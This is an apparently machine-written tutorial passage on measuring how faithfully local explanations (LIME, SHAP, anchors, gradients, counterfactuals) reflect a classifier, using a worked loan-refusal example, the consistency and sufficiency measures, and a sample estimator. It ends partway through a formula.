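# Evaluating the faithfulness of local explanations

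## What a local explanation is and what faithfulness asks of it

A local explanation is a statement about why a machine-learning model gave its output for one input, such as why it rejected one loan application. People want such explanations because modern models are so large. A reader can follow a small decision tree from top to bottom, but not several hundred trees combined or a neural network. Researchers have therefore written procedures, known as explainers, that probe a finished model and return a short account of a single prediction: a rule, a set of numbers, some marked words, or another example to compare with the input. The account is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents how the model behaves. Because an explainer returns an account whether or not it is faithful, someone has to check the account against the model's behavior.

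United States law already requires faithful explanations in consumer credit. A lender that refuses an application must send the applicant a notice of its principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rule, those reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). Without that requirement, a lender could reject applicants because of a protected characteristic and give an innocuous reason instead.

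### One refusal, eight explanations

Suppose a lender's model reads three fields on a form: annual income, existing debt, and years in the present job. An applicant earns £30,000, owes £25,000 and has held her job for five years. Call her application $x$. The model gives it a score $s(x)$, on a scale where a higher number means a stronger case for refusal:

$$s(x) = 120 - 2 \times \text{income} + \text{debt} - \text{years}$$

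with money in thousands of pounds. Her score is $120 - 60 + 25 - 5 = 80$. The classifier $f$ turns scores into decisions. It refuses every application that scores above 50, so $f(x)$ is a refusal. (The score always measures support for the output under explanation, so it remains a refusal score even at applications that the model would approve.) Nobody needs an explainer for a formula this short, but a reader can check every number below by hand.

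Two more symbols come from *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022). The explainer is a function $e$, and $e(x)$ is the explanation it returns for $x$. The test distribution $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs on which people will use the explainer, here the lender's future applicants. In this example, the average applicant under $\mu$ earns £42,000, owes £12,000 and has been in their job for three years, which gives a score of 45.

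Some explainers return a condition that the application meets, such as "income below £36,000 and debt above £10,000". One way to get such a condition is to fit a decision tree to the model's decisions and read off the path from the root to the leaf that contains $x$.

An anchor is a rule meant to keep the prediction the same whatever the other fields contain. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, require that at least a chosen share of the inputs satisfying the rule, 0.95 in their examples, get the same prediction. Their search starts from an empty rule and tries adding each condition that is true of the input. It samples altered inputs that satisfy each candidate rule and keeps the candidate that most often preserves the prediction. It stops when the samples give enough confidence that the rule meets the threshold. For the loan, it might first try "income at most £30,000". That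 rule fails for somebody on exactly £30,000 with no debt and ten years in the job, who scores 50 and gets the loan. Adding "and debt at least £20,000" leaves very few exceptions, since an applicant who meets both conditions would need at least thirty years in the job to get the loan. On real lending data, the search returned rules of this kind, such as a credit score of 649 or less for a loan that the model predicted would go bad.

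A rationale is an explanation that picks out part of the input without scoring it. The best-known kind is highlighted text. On the form, a rationale would mark the income and debt boxes. If the model read a letter from the applicant instead, the rationale might mark the word "overdraft". People usually choose the marked parts by scoring every feature and keeping the top few.

Where the explanation consists of the scores themselves, it is a feature attribution. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, gets its scores by experiment. It switches parts of the input off at random, asks the model to score each altered input $z$, and gives each one a weight $\pi_x(z)$ that shrinks with its distance from $x$. Then it looks for a simple linear model $g$, with a cap on the number of features, that makes the weighted error

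$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(s(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

small. If a switched-off field takes its average value and the cap is two, the result for the loan is roughly +24 for income and +13 for debt, with years in the job left out. LIME's inventors add a caution: where a model bends sharply even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Start with the average score, which is what one would expect of an applicant about whom one knows nothing. Reveal her fields one at a time and record how far each one moves the expected score. Since the movement can depend on the order, average over all orders. With $M$ fields, and $v(S)$ for the expected score once the fields in the set $S$ are known, field $i$ receives

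$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

For a linear model with independent fields, the order makes no difference, and each attribution is the field's weight times the difference between its value and the average. Income gets $-2 \times (30 - 42) = +24$, debt gets +13 and years in the job get −2. The base value plus all the attributions equals the output, here $45 + 24 + 13 - 2 = 80$. This property is called additivity. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one additive attribution has this property together with two others, but their proof assumes a definition of what it means for a field to be missing.

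A gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each field changes, takes less computation. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed it as an explanation of any single classification. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that field slightly would raise or lower the prediction, and its size shows by how much. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the idea to image classifiers, using one backward pass through the network to map the pixels that matter. The loan gradient is −2 for income, +1 for debt and −1 for years. Because the model is linear, every other applicant has the same gradient, including those who got their loans.

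The remaining explainers return an example. A nearest-neighbour explainer returns the stored reference case closest to $x$, say an earlier applicant with £31,000 of income, £24,000 of debt and four years in the job, whom the model also refused. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define it as a statement that the model returned its output because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different one if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. Their example, whose figures are used here, is an applicant refused a loan who would have been offered one if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. In the formula above, that raise brings her to 50, which is just enough, while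 clearing her whole debt leaves her at 55, which is not. An ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but the size of a change depends on the distance measure chosen, and Wachter and colleagues suggest that several different counterfactuals may help more than the single closest. For this applicant, an income of £40,000 with a debt of £15,000 would also have led to an offer.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

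Suppose the lender writes to the applicant, "We could not be confident in the stability of your employment." Loan officers do write such things, and she would probably believe it. But the explanation is wrong about the model, because her five years in the job, longer than the average applicant's, lowered her refusal score by two points.

An explanation can fail in the opposite way by reproducing the whole model. That would take only one line here, but the lending model in the anchors experiments consisted of 400 boosted trees, and a complete list of them would be accurate but useless to any applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge in the LIME paper that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. They require only that it match the model's behaviour near the input.

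Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for judging plausibility and faithfulness separately. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects the model's reasoning process. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give the judge, because it gives the judge no reason to doubt it. Such explanations are easy to produce, since a text generator trained on human-written explanations will learn to sound like people, and nothing in its training ties it to the model it is supposed to explain.

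An explanation can be useful without being even roughly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that marks words in a text to explain a classifier's output. The system marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the outputs with sensible-looking marks, and their own decisions improve, even though the marks carry no information about which words influenced the classifier.

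They draw some strict rules from this. A test of faithfulness should not rely on people's opinions of an explanation, since anyone who could tell whether it was right would already understand the model. It should not use human-supplied right answers either, because an explainer has to account for the model's mistakes as accurately as for its successes. Better performance by users does not count as evidence of faithfulness. A model that its designers call interpretable by construction has to pass the same tests as any other. The first rule assumes an opaque model. Anyone with the loan formula can see that the sentence about employment is false, so a model whose workings are known in advance is useful for checking explanations.

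They also object to the yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness that most earlier studies reached. An explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so the two will disagree on some inputs, and a determined critic will find one. Every practical explainer fails by that standard. The rule "income at most £30,000", which is wrong about a few long-serving applicants without debts, would fail along with the letter about employment, which is wrong about the very case it describes. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness measured by degree. The degree might vary between models, tasks or regions of the input space, so one could rely on an explainer for some applications and distrust it for others.

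### What the explanation claims

Even if faithfulness is a matter of degree, we still have to say what an explanation should be faithful to. The phrase "reasoning process" is not much help, as Jacovi and Goldberg admit when they ask how anyone would compare two of them. They found that the existing tests rested on three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. None of these is safe to rely on. For example, a lookup table that listed the right decision for every possible application would always agree with the loan formula without computing anything. Under the first assumption, the table and the formula reason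 in the same way, so an explainer that explained them differently would count as unfaithful. That may be acceptable to somebody who can only submit applications and read the decisions, but the assumption can't be used to answer questions about what happens inside the model.

Even if we consider only the model's behaviour, an explanation may not specify what it is supposed to be true of. Shanklin and colleagues argue that accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim, and that rationales and attributions do not specify theirs. A mark around "income: £30,000" is neither true nor false until somebody decides what the mark means. In the loan example, an explanation could mean at least four things.

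- Same reason, same decision: the model also refuses the other applicants to whom the explainer gives this explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues call the extent to which this holds consistency.
- This property is enough: the model refuses any applicant who has the stated property, even one for whom the explainer gave a different reason. Their name for this is sufficiency.
- The decision depends on this: if the income figure were missing, or an average one stood in its place, the case for refusal would weaken. Tests that remove parts of the input address this claim.
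- These numbers predict the change: if income carries +24, an average income in its place lowers the score by 24, and average values for income and debt together lower it by 37.

Some explanations come close to specifying which of these they mean. An anchor is a claim that a property is enough for the decision, and it shows exactly which other applicants it covers. A counterfactual can similarly be read as a claim that the model gives the original decision to every application closer to $x$ than the changed one. The range of a LIME explanation is less clear. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in one film review. A reader who assumed the same for the paper's second review would be wrong, because the explanation doesn't indicate where it stops applying.

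Whether an explanation passes can depend on which claim we test. The mark around the applicant's income could mean that her income is enough for a refusal. If we keep her income and set her debt and years to their averages, the score is 69, which is still a refusal, so the explanation passes. The mark could also mean that she would have had the loan if not for her income. If we set her income to the average of £42,000 and leave the rest alone, the score is 56 and she is still refused, so the explanation fails. It would have passed if we had replaced her income with £45,000.

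Attributions also depend on the point of comparison. Income contributes +24 to the refusal when measured against the average applicant, but +40 when measured against an approved applicant who earns £50,000, owes £10,000 and has five years in the job. The contribution of years in the job changes from −2 to zero. Both sets of numbers add up to the right score and are true of the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of the disagreements between attribution methods to such choices, including what a method puts in place of an absent feature and which altered inputs it counts as nearby. They ask authors to report those choices along with the scores. A lender who tells the applicant that her income added 24 points should therefore also tell her whose income it was compared with.

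## Defining faithfulness as consistency and sufficiency

An explanation for a refusal can imply that the model also refuses other applicants who get the same explanation, and that it refuses anyone who has the stated property. Dasgupta and colleagues turn each claim into a probability. Their framework works for any classifier $f$ and any explainer $e$, including those whose inner workings can't be inspected. Its scores range from 0 to 1, which allows for the degrees of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted.

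### The two measures

Write $\pi$ for a particular explanation, such as "high debt", and let $C_\pi$ be the set of inputs to which the explainer gives it:

$$C_\pi = \{x : e(x) = \pi\}.$$

For an applicant $x$ with explanation $\pi$, the explainer's local consistency is the probability that an applicant drawn from those with the same explanation gets the same decision:

$$m^c(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid x' \in C_\pi\big).$$

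Global consistency, $m^c$, is the average of $m^c(x)$ over applicants drawn from the test distribution $\mu$, so common kinds of applicant count for more than rare ones.

Sufficiency also takes in people who have high debt but got some other explanation. Its definition needs a relation $A(x', \pi)$, which holds when $\pi$ applies to $x'$. If "high debt" means at least £20,000, it applies to everybody who owes £22,000, whatever the lender told them. Dasgupta and colleagues call explanations intelligible when it is always possible to assess whether this relation holds. The answer may depend only on the input, never on its true or predicted label. Local sufficiency is then

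$$m^s(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid A(x', e(x))\big),$$

and global sufficiency, $m^s$, is again the average over $\mu$. In the published version of the paper, Dasgupta and colleagues warn that other researchers use both words with different meanings. Rationale sufficiency, which belongs with the tests that change the input, is a drop in the model's score and not a probability of this kind.

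Suppose 40 applicants have high debt, all equally likely under $\mu$, and the model refuses 38 of them. The explainer gives the explanation "high debt" to 30 of them, and the model refuses all 30. The other ten get explanations that mention income. For any of the 30, consistency is 30/30 = 1 and sufficiency is 38/40 = 0.95. The two successful applicants didn't get the "high debt" explanation, so they lower only the sufficiency. Dasgupta and colleagues computed an anchor with the same pattern for a record in US census data. The model made the same prediction for all 2,364 test records that got this anchor as their explanation, but for only 7,049 of the 7,438 records to which the anchor applied.

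Consistency can also be lower than sufficiency. Say the model refuses 36 of the 40, and the explainer gives "high debt" to only ten of them, of whom the model refuses eight. For one of those eight, consistency is 8/10 = 0.8 and sufficiency is 36/40 = 0.9. Consistency is lower because the ten include two of the four applicants the model accepted. The scores are much worse for those two, whose explanation points to the opposite decision. Their consistency is 2/10 = 0.2 and their sufficiency is 4/40 = 0.1. Averaged over all ten people, consistency is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$.

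### Guessing the decision from the explanation

That average is also the accuracy of one way to guess a decision from its explanation alone. Given the explanation "high debt", the method picks a random applicant who got the same explanation and repeats that applicant's decision. Dasgupta and colleagues call this the Gibbs decoder. In the group of ten, it guesses "refused" eight times in ten and is right 68% of the time. Its accuracy over all explanations equals the global consistency because both are the chance that two independent draws from the same group have the same label.

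A cleverer guesser would answer "refused" every time and be right in 80% of cases. The two can never be very far apart. If $E_G$ is the error rate of the Gibbs decoder and $E_O$ is the lowest error rate that any guesser can achieve from the explanation alone, then

$$E_O \le E_G \le 2E_O.$$

To prove this, take one explanation and let $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$ be the shares of the different labels among the inputs that get it. The best guesser always names the commonest label and errs with probability $1 - p_1$. The Gibbs decoder names label $j$ with probability $p_j$ and is then wrong with probability $1 - p_j$, so its error is

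$$\sum_j p_j(1 - p_j) = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2.$$

No share is larger than $p_1$, so $\sum_j p_j^2 \le p_1 \sum_j p_j = p_1$, and the Gibbs error is at least $1 - p_1$. For the upper bound, note that the sum of squares is at least its first term, $p_1^2$. The Gibbs error is therefore at most

$$1 - p_1^2 = (1 + p_1)(1 - p_1),$$

and since $1 + p_1$ is never more than 2, this is at most twice the best guesser's error.

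Both inequalities hold for every explanation, so they also hold for the average over explanations. In the group of ten, the errors are 0.2 and 0.32.

The bound makes a consistency score easier to interpret. If an explainer has a consistency of 0.9, the best guesser is right between 90% and 95% of the time. But that guesser has to know which decisions usually go with each explanation, and an applicant with a single letter from the lender doesn't know that. Unlike sufficiency, consistency also doesn't depend on what the words in an explanation mean. If the lender wrote "code 7" in every letter that now says "high debt", the groups would be the same and so would the score.

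### Rules that state where they apply

The measures are simplest for a decision tree fitted to the model's decisions. Every applicant falls into exactly one leaf and gets the path to that leaf as an explanation. The path therefore applies to precisely the applicants who get it, and consistency equals sufficiency. Statisticians already have a name for the probability that two random draws from a leaf have different labels, $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$. It is the leaf's Gini index, and

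$$m^c = m^s = 1 - \sum_{\text{leaves } \pi} \mu(C_\pi) \times \text{Gini}(\pi).$$

Take a tree with two leaves. The high-debt leaf holds 40% of applicants, of whom the model refuses 90%, and the other leaf holds 60%, of whom it refuses 10%. Each leaf has a Gini index of $1 - 0.81 - 0.01 = 0.18$, so the tree scores 0.82 on both measures. Its own predictions agree with the model 90% of the time. The score is lower because it is the accuracy of the Gibbs decoder, not of the best guesser. (Dasgupta and colleagues also write the measure as the probability that two independent draws agree, given that they share an explanation. Read literally, that would weight each leaf by the square of its share of applicants. The definition and the Gini formula use the share itself.)

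An anchor amounts to a box in the space of inputs. Its local sufficiency is the share of inputs in the box that get the same prediction as $x$, which Ribeiro and colleagues call precision. Global sufficiency is the average precision. This holds only if precision is measured under $\mu$, but the anchor search estimates it on altered copies of the input. Those copies may pair high incomes with high debts more often than real applicants do, so an anchor that passed the search at 0.95 can have a higher or lower sufficiency among real applicants. Consistency can also be above or below the precision, as in the two cases of 40 applicants, because it concerns only the inputs for which the search returned the same box.

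A rationale likewise covers every input that has the same values for the marked features. Read strictly, a rationale that marks "income: £30,000" covers only people who earn exactly £30,000, which is probably a much smaller group than the applicant would suppose.

Dasgupta and colleagues group trees, anchors and rationales as explicitly scoped rules. Each explanation $\pi$ describes a region $S_\pi$ that contains the input it explains, and it is easy to check whether any other input lies in that region. For any explainer that returns such regions, the relation $A(x, \pi)$ means $x \in S_\pi$, and sufficiency is the average precision of the regions.

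### Attributions

An attribution usually doesn't specify which inputs it applies to. Our applicant's explanation was +24 for income, +13 for debt and −2 for years in the job, but it is unclear whether this also applies to her neighbor, who earns £33,000. If it applies to everybody who would get the same three numbers, sufficiency is the same as consistency. It could instead apply to everybody within a chosen distance of her. Suppose the distance between two applications is the sum of the differences in their fields, counted in thousands of pounds and in years. A change of one unit lowers the score by at most two points, so the model refuses every application less than 15 units from hers, and sufficiency within that distance is 1. If the explanation applies to the whole pool of applicants, sufficiency is the share that the model refuses. We can't tell from the three numbers which reading is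 right, so Dasgupta and colleagues leave sufficiency undefined for attributions and analyse only consistency. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, instead makes the region part of the explanation when setting up the problem for an outside auditor.

LIME is not perfectly consistent. The counterexample is an XOR model that puts an input in one class if its two features have the same sign and in the other if their signs differ, so (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) get different labels. Yet LIME gives both inputs the same explanation, with an importance of 0.44 for the second feature and none for the first. This happens because LIME fits its linear model to whichever class the input got. A positive second feature is evidence for "same sign" near (2.5, 0.5), where the first feature stays positive, and for "different signs" near (−2.5, 0.5). If LIME had scored "same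 sign" at both points, the explanations would have differed, because the second feature's importance would have been negative at (−2.5, 0.5). The counterexample is correct, but it depends on the convention of scoring the predicted class.

SHAP does better because its attributions and the base value add up to the model's score. Two applicants with the same attributions therefore get the same score and the same decision, which makes SHAP perfectly consistent under certain conditions.

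This result holds only for exact Shapley values. The Shapley formula adds up a term for every subset of the other fields, more than 500 million of them on a form with 30 fields, so software often has to approximate. Rounding alone can also break the result. Suppose an applicant who earns £41,000, owes £14,000 and has two years in the job has attributions of +2, +2 and +1 and a score of 50, so she gets the loan. With one year in the job, the third attribution becomes +2, the score becomes 51 and the model refuses her. Rounded to the nearest ten, both explanations are 0, 0, 0, although the decisions differ.

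The base value also has to be the same for everybody. Our applicant's attributions add up to 35, which with a base of 45 gives a score of 80 and a refusal. If the lender compared someone else with a group whose average score is 10, the same attributions would give a score of 45 and a loan. The score must also determine the label. It does when the model refuses everyone above 50, but with three possible decisions, a score of 0.4 for one of them isn't enough to tell whether another scored higher. If the explainer always explains the score of the predicted class, as LIME did in the XOR example, the same total can again correspond to different labels.

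Gradients do poorly on the loan model because all applicants have the same gradient and so fall into one group. If the model refuses 30% of them, consistency is $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.58$, the same as for an explainer that returns nothing. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a gradient determines a function only up to an additive constant, so the explanation must also supply this offset. Adding the constant in the loan formula, 120, would not help, because it is also the same for every applicant. Adding the applicant's own score, 80, would give perfect consistency.

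### Neighbors and counterfactuals

A nearest-neighbor explainer groups inputs by their nearest stored case, and consistency measures how similarly the model treats the inputs in each group. To measure sufficiency, we must also decide which inputs a stored case applies to. If it applies to every input that has it as the nearest case, the two measures coincide, as they did for trees, but checking whether it applies requires the whole collection of stored cases. If it applies to every input within a fixed distance $\tau$, a reader can check this with only the case itself, and the explanation becomes a rule with an explicit scope. The threshold $\tau$ must then be large enough to include the input being explained.

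The framework defines a counterfactual explanation as the closest input that gets a different label. With only two labels, exact counterfactuals are perfectly consistent, because all inputs that share a counterfactual must have the other label. For example, if a model either accepts or refuses applications, everyone whose counterfactual is a particular accepted application must have been refused. With three labels, this consistency is not guaranteed.

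For sufficiency, Dasgupta and colleagues read a counterfactual as asserting that every input closer to $x$ than the counterfactual has the label $f(x)$. By the distance used above, our applicant's closest successful application has an income of £45,000 and everything else unchanged, 15 units away. The model refuses every closer application, so the assertion is true and its sufficiency is 1. The alternative of a £40,000 income with a £15,000 debt is 20 units away. Some closer applications succeed, such as hers with an income of £46,000, so on this reading the alternative can have a sufficiency below 1, even though it would also have got her the loan. Wachter and colleagues recommended offering several counterfactuals, but an explainer that does so can score lower under this framework.

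### What the definitions take for granted

An explainer in this framework is a function, so the same input always gets the same explanation. LIME samples at random, so its explanation for the same input can change between runs. For randomized explainers, Dasgupta and colleagues suggest fixing one random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. The resulting score describes the explainer with that seed, so a lender that uses a new seed for each applicant would need to know how much the score varies between seeds. Despite its name, consistency also doesn't require similar people to get similar explanations. An explainer could give one refused applicant the explanation "high debt" and a very similar applicant "low income", and consistency would still be perfect if the model refuses everyone who gets either explanation.

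Sufficiency also assumes that people can agree on when a property holds. They will agree about "debt of at least £20,000", but two auditors with different ideas of stability may disagree about "unstable employment" and so give the same explanation different scores.

Consistency and sufficiency also depend on $\mu$, the distribution of applicants. Suppose the lender opens a branch in a richer town, where high-debt applicants earn more and the model refuses only 20 out of 40 of them. The sufficiency of "high debt" for a refused applicant falls from 0.95 to 0.5, though neither the model nor the explanation has changed. Dasgupta and colleagues accept this, and treat it as a reason to measure faithfulness again wherever a system is used. In their example, an explanation of an animal recognizer could reasonably ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia. But nobody has next year's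 applicants to measure on. Averages over $\mu$ can also hide failures that affect few people. If an explanation points to the wrong decision for 1% of applicants and the right one for everybody else, the decoder bound guarantees a consistency of at least 0.98, even if the 1% all belong to the same minority.

The most serious limitation is that both measures compare only decisions, not the reasons for them. A second lender's model might ignore debt and refuse everybody from certain postcodes, where the applicants happen to be exactly those with high debt. An explainer that outputs "high debt" for these applicants and "no high debt" for everybody else has a consistency of 1 and a sufficiency of 1. Yet its explanations would break the credit rule that a lender's stated reasons must describe the factors the model actually considered. Changing the debt on one application while keeping the postcode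 fixed would reveal that the model ignores debt, but no amount of sampling from $\mu$ would.

Consistency is also very easy to achieve. An explainer that gives every refused applicant the explanation "the model refused your application", and every other applicant "the model approved your application", has a perfect score. SHAP's perfect score similarly depends only on the total. If the explainer moved all 35 points to years in the job, the field that actually counted slightly in the applicant's favor, and did the same for everybody, consistency would still be 1.

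Sufficiency is harder to cheat because the relation $A$ is not allowed to refer to the predicted label. However, an explanation can still restate the model's decision rule, since the decision is a function of the input. For example, "the formula gives more than 50" describes a region of inputs and has a sufficiency of 1. That is a good explanation for a formula with three fields, but the corresponding statement for a large neural network would contain the entire network. Repeating the whole application form as the explanation also gets perfect scores by definition, because it applies only to people with identical details. In practice, a sample can't confirm these scores if no explanation occurs in it twice.

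### Short sufficient reasons are hard to find

People therefore want an explanation that is short and still has high sufficiency. Logicians have studied a version of this without probabilities. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines sufficient reasons for classifiers that are Boolean functions, which take yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the input that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and that would lose this guarantee if any fact were removed. As a rationale, it would have a sufficiency of 1 under every test distribution, so we would not need to know $\mu$.

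The guarantee has a cost in length. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, note that altering a small region of a picture can often change an image classifier's prediction. A reason that rules out every such change has to cover most of the picture, however small the object in it is. They therefore allow exceptions. For a Boolean classifier $f$ with $d$ features and an input $x$, they call a set $S$ of features $\delta$-relevant if

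$$\Pr_y\big(f(y) = f(x) \mid y_S = x_S\big) \ge \delta,$$

where $y$ is uniformly random over all inputs and $y_S = x_S$ means that it agrees with $x$ on $S$. In the vocabulary of Dasgupta and colleagues, the rationale $S$ has a local sufficiency of at least $\delta$ when $\mu$ is uniform. One of their examples is a classifier that checks whether a string of eight binary digits contains three zeros in a row. For the input 01000010, fixing three consecutive zeros is enough to settle the answer. There are two ways to choose them, so even the shortest reason need not be unique.

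Finding short sets is hard in general. For any fixed $\delta$ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether a $\delta$-relevant set of at most $k$ features exists is complete for the complexity class $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$, which Wäldchen and colleagues describe as beyond the scope of conventional computing. There are $2^d$ sets of features to search, and checking each one requires finding the share of possible completions that leave the decision unchanged.

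Sampling largely removes the second difficulty if a small gap around $\delta$ is acceptable. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, gives a formula for the number of random completions needed. For a gap of 0.05, the formula gives 879, regardless of the number of features. With that many samples, the verdict on one candidate set has at least a two-thirds chance of being right, and more samples raise that chance.

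Even so, no algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the classifier can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for any $\alpha$ above zero, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Marking all $d$ features already comes within a factor of $d$, so the best possible guarantee is barely better than that.

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false makes a given logical formula true. It builds a classifier from the formula and adds a long block of extra features. If some assignment works, a small set of features is enough to preserve the classifier's output. If none does, the set must include nearly all of the extra block, which can be made far longer than the small set. An algorithm that found a set close to the smallest size could tell the two cases apart, and so solve a problem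 with no known fast general method.

The result extends to neural networks, because they can imitate Boolean circuits. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that it also extends to anchors under many of the distributions from which the search might sample. The result concerns the worst case, though. Some models, such as the loan formula, have short reasons that are easy to find, and an anchor search may well do fine on an ordinary lending model. But if the search returns a rule with nine conditions, the lender generally can't be sure that a rule with two wouldn't have done as well. Checking whether a given rule is sufficient is much easier than finding the shortest sufficient rule.

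### Faithfulness as one requirement among several

Four years after the framework, Moshkovitz and Frost returned to these questions with a larger group. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that explainability researchers have wrongly built methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. They had a language model answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve. Some 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a user study. These figures are rough, and they reflect what the papers claim rather than the quality of the tests. When the researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand, they agreed with 88%.

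They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and almost a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

They consider faithfulness usually necessary but rarely enough. It is unnecessary, in their view, when a person only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. Otherwise, an explanation that claims to reflect the model has to be consistent with the model's behavior, and should also have whatever other properties its use requires. A counterfactual can correctly identify exactly where the model changes its decision and still be useless, if it tells a refused applicant that she would have got the loan at a different age. A heat map can correctly highlight a lesion that the radiologist had already found, without helping with the diagnosis or the next step.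 They would treat the value of properties such as stability and brevity as a hypothesis, and have researchers test whether better scores on them improve performance at a specific task.

Their checklist for new papers has five items: a precise definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a faithfulness test that matches the goal, a concrete use, and an evaluation with people in that setting. They cite the 2022 framework as a good example of the faithfulness item. It also does well on definitions and refutable claims. It does little to address concrete uses or evaluation with people, because Dasgupta and colleagues chose not to consider whether explanations make sense to people.

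Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that explanation methods might succeed before anyone has a theory of them, as deep learning did. They answer that deep learning had a clear sign of progress, measurably better predictions, and that explainability has none. That seems right about faithfulness, since two tests can rank the same pair of methods in opposite orders. But their survey gives the objection a little support. About three quarters of respondents said explanations had helped them at least moderately, although people who had found the methods useful may have been more willing to answer.

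## Estimating consistency and sufficiency from a sample

Consistency and sufficiency are averages over all the applicants a lender will ever meet, so nobody can compute them exactly. Dasgupta and colleagues estimate them from a sample. Their procedure needs only the model's decisions and the explainer's explanations, so the lender can run it without knowing which applicants would have repaid their loans.

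### Counting matches

To estimate global consistency, we draw $n$ inputs from the test distribution $\mu$ and record the decision and the explanation for each. Then, for each input, we take the other sampled inputs with the same explanation and compute the fraction that got the same decision. If no other sampled input has that explanation, the fraction counts as zero. The estimate is the average of the $n$ fractions.

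In symbols, let $a_i$ be the number of other sampled inputs with the same explanation as $x_i$, and $b_i$ the number of those that also got the same decision. The estimate is

$$\widehat{M} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,a_i > 0} \frac{b_i}{a_i}.$$

Neither count includes $x_i$ itself, which would always agree with itself.

Suppose six applicants get the explanations A, A, A, B, B and C, and the decisions +, +, −, −, − and +, where + is a refusal. The first applicant shares A with two others, and the model refused one of them, so her fraction is 1/2. The second applicant's fraction is also 1/2. The third got a loan while the other two with explanation A did not, so his is 0. The two applicants with B agree with each other and score 1 each. The sixth is alone with C and scores 0. The estimate is

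$$\frac{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0}{6} = 0.5.$$

Leaving out the sixth applicant would give 3/5 = 0.6, but that figure would describe only the explanations that several people get. We can't tell from a single letter whether C is a good explanation or whether equal numbers of refused and successful applicants in the wider population get it.

The formula for sufficiency is the same, except that $a_i$ counts the other inputs to which the explanation of $x_i$ applies, whatever explanation they got. Suppose C also applies to the first applicant, while A and B apply only to the people who got them. The sixth applicant can now be compared with the first. Both were refused, so the sixth fraction becomes 1 and the estimate of sufficiency is 4/6, or about 0.67. A rule can therefore sometimes be tested even if the explainer gave it only once.

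### Why the estimate is too low on average

Let $p(\pi)$ be the share of all inputs that get explanation $\pi$, and $q(\pi)$ the share to which it applies. For consistency, "applies" just means "gets", so the two are equal. Take an input $x$ with explanation $\pi$. Each of the other $n-1$ inputs matches it with probability $q(\pi)$, so the probability that none of them does is $(1-q(\pi))^{n-1}$. In that case $x$ contributes zero. If there are some matches, each has the same decision as $x$ with probability $m(x)$, the true local score, so the fraction is right on average. Putting the two cases together,

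$$\mathbb{E}[\widehat{M}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\Big[\big(1 - (1-q(e(x)))^{n-1}\big)\, m(x)\Big].$$

The factor in front of $m(x)$ is at most 1, so the estimate can be too low on average but not too high. The bias is greatest for rare explanations. If 1% of applicants receive an explanation, its estimated score is on average 37% too low in a sample of 100, but the bias is negligible in a sample of 1,000.

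Dasgupta and colleagues demonstrated this on the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records from which a model predicts whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained six decision trees with between 64 and 2,048 leaves and used each tree to explain its own predictions, so the true consistency and sufficiency were both 1. If a tree has 2,048 equally likely leaves, the formula becomes

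$$\mathbb{E}[\widehat{M}] = 1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2048}\right)^{n-1},$$

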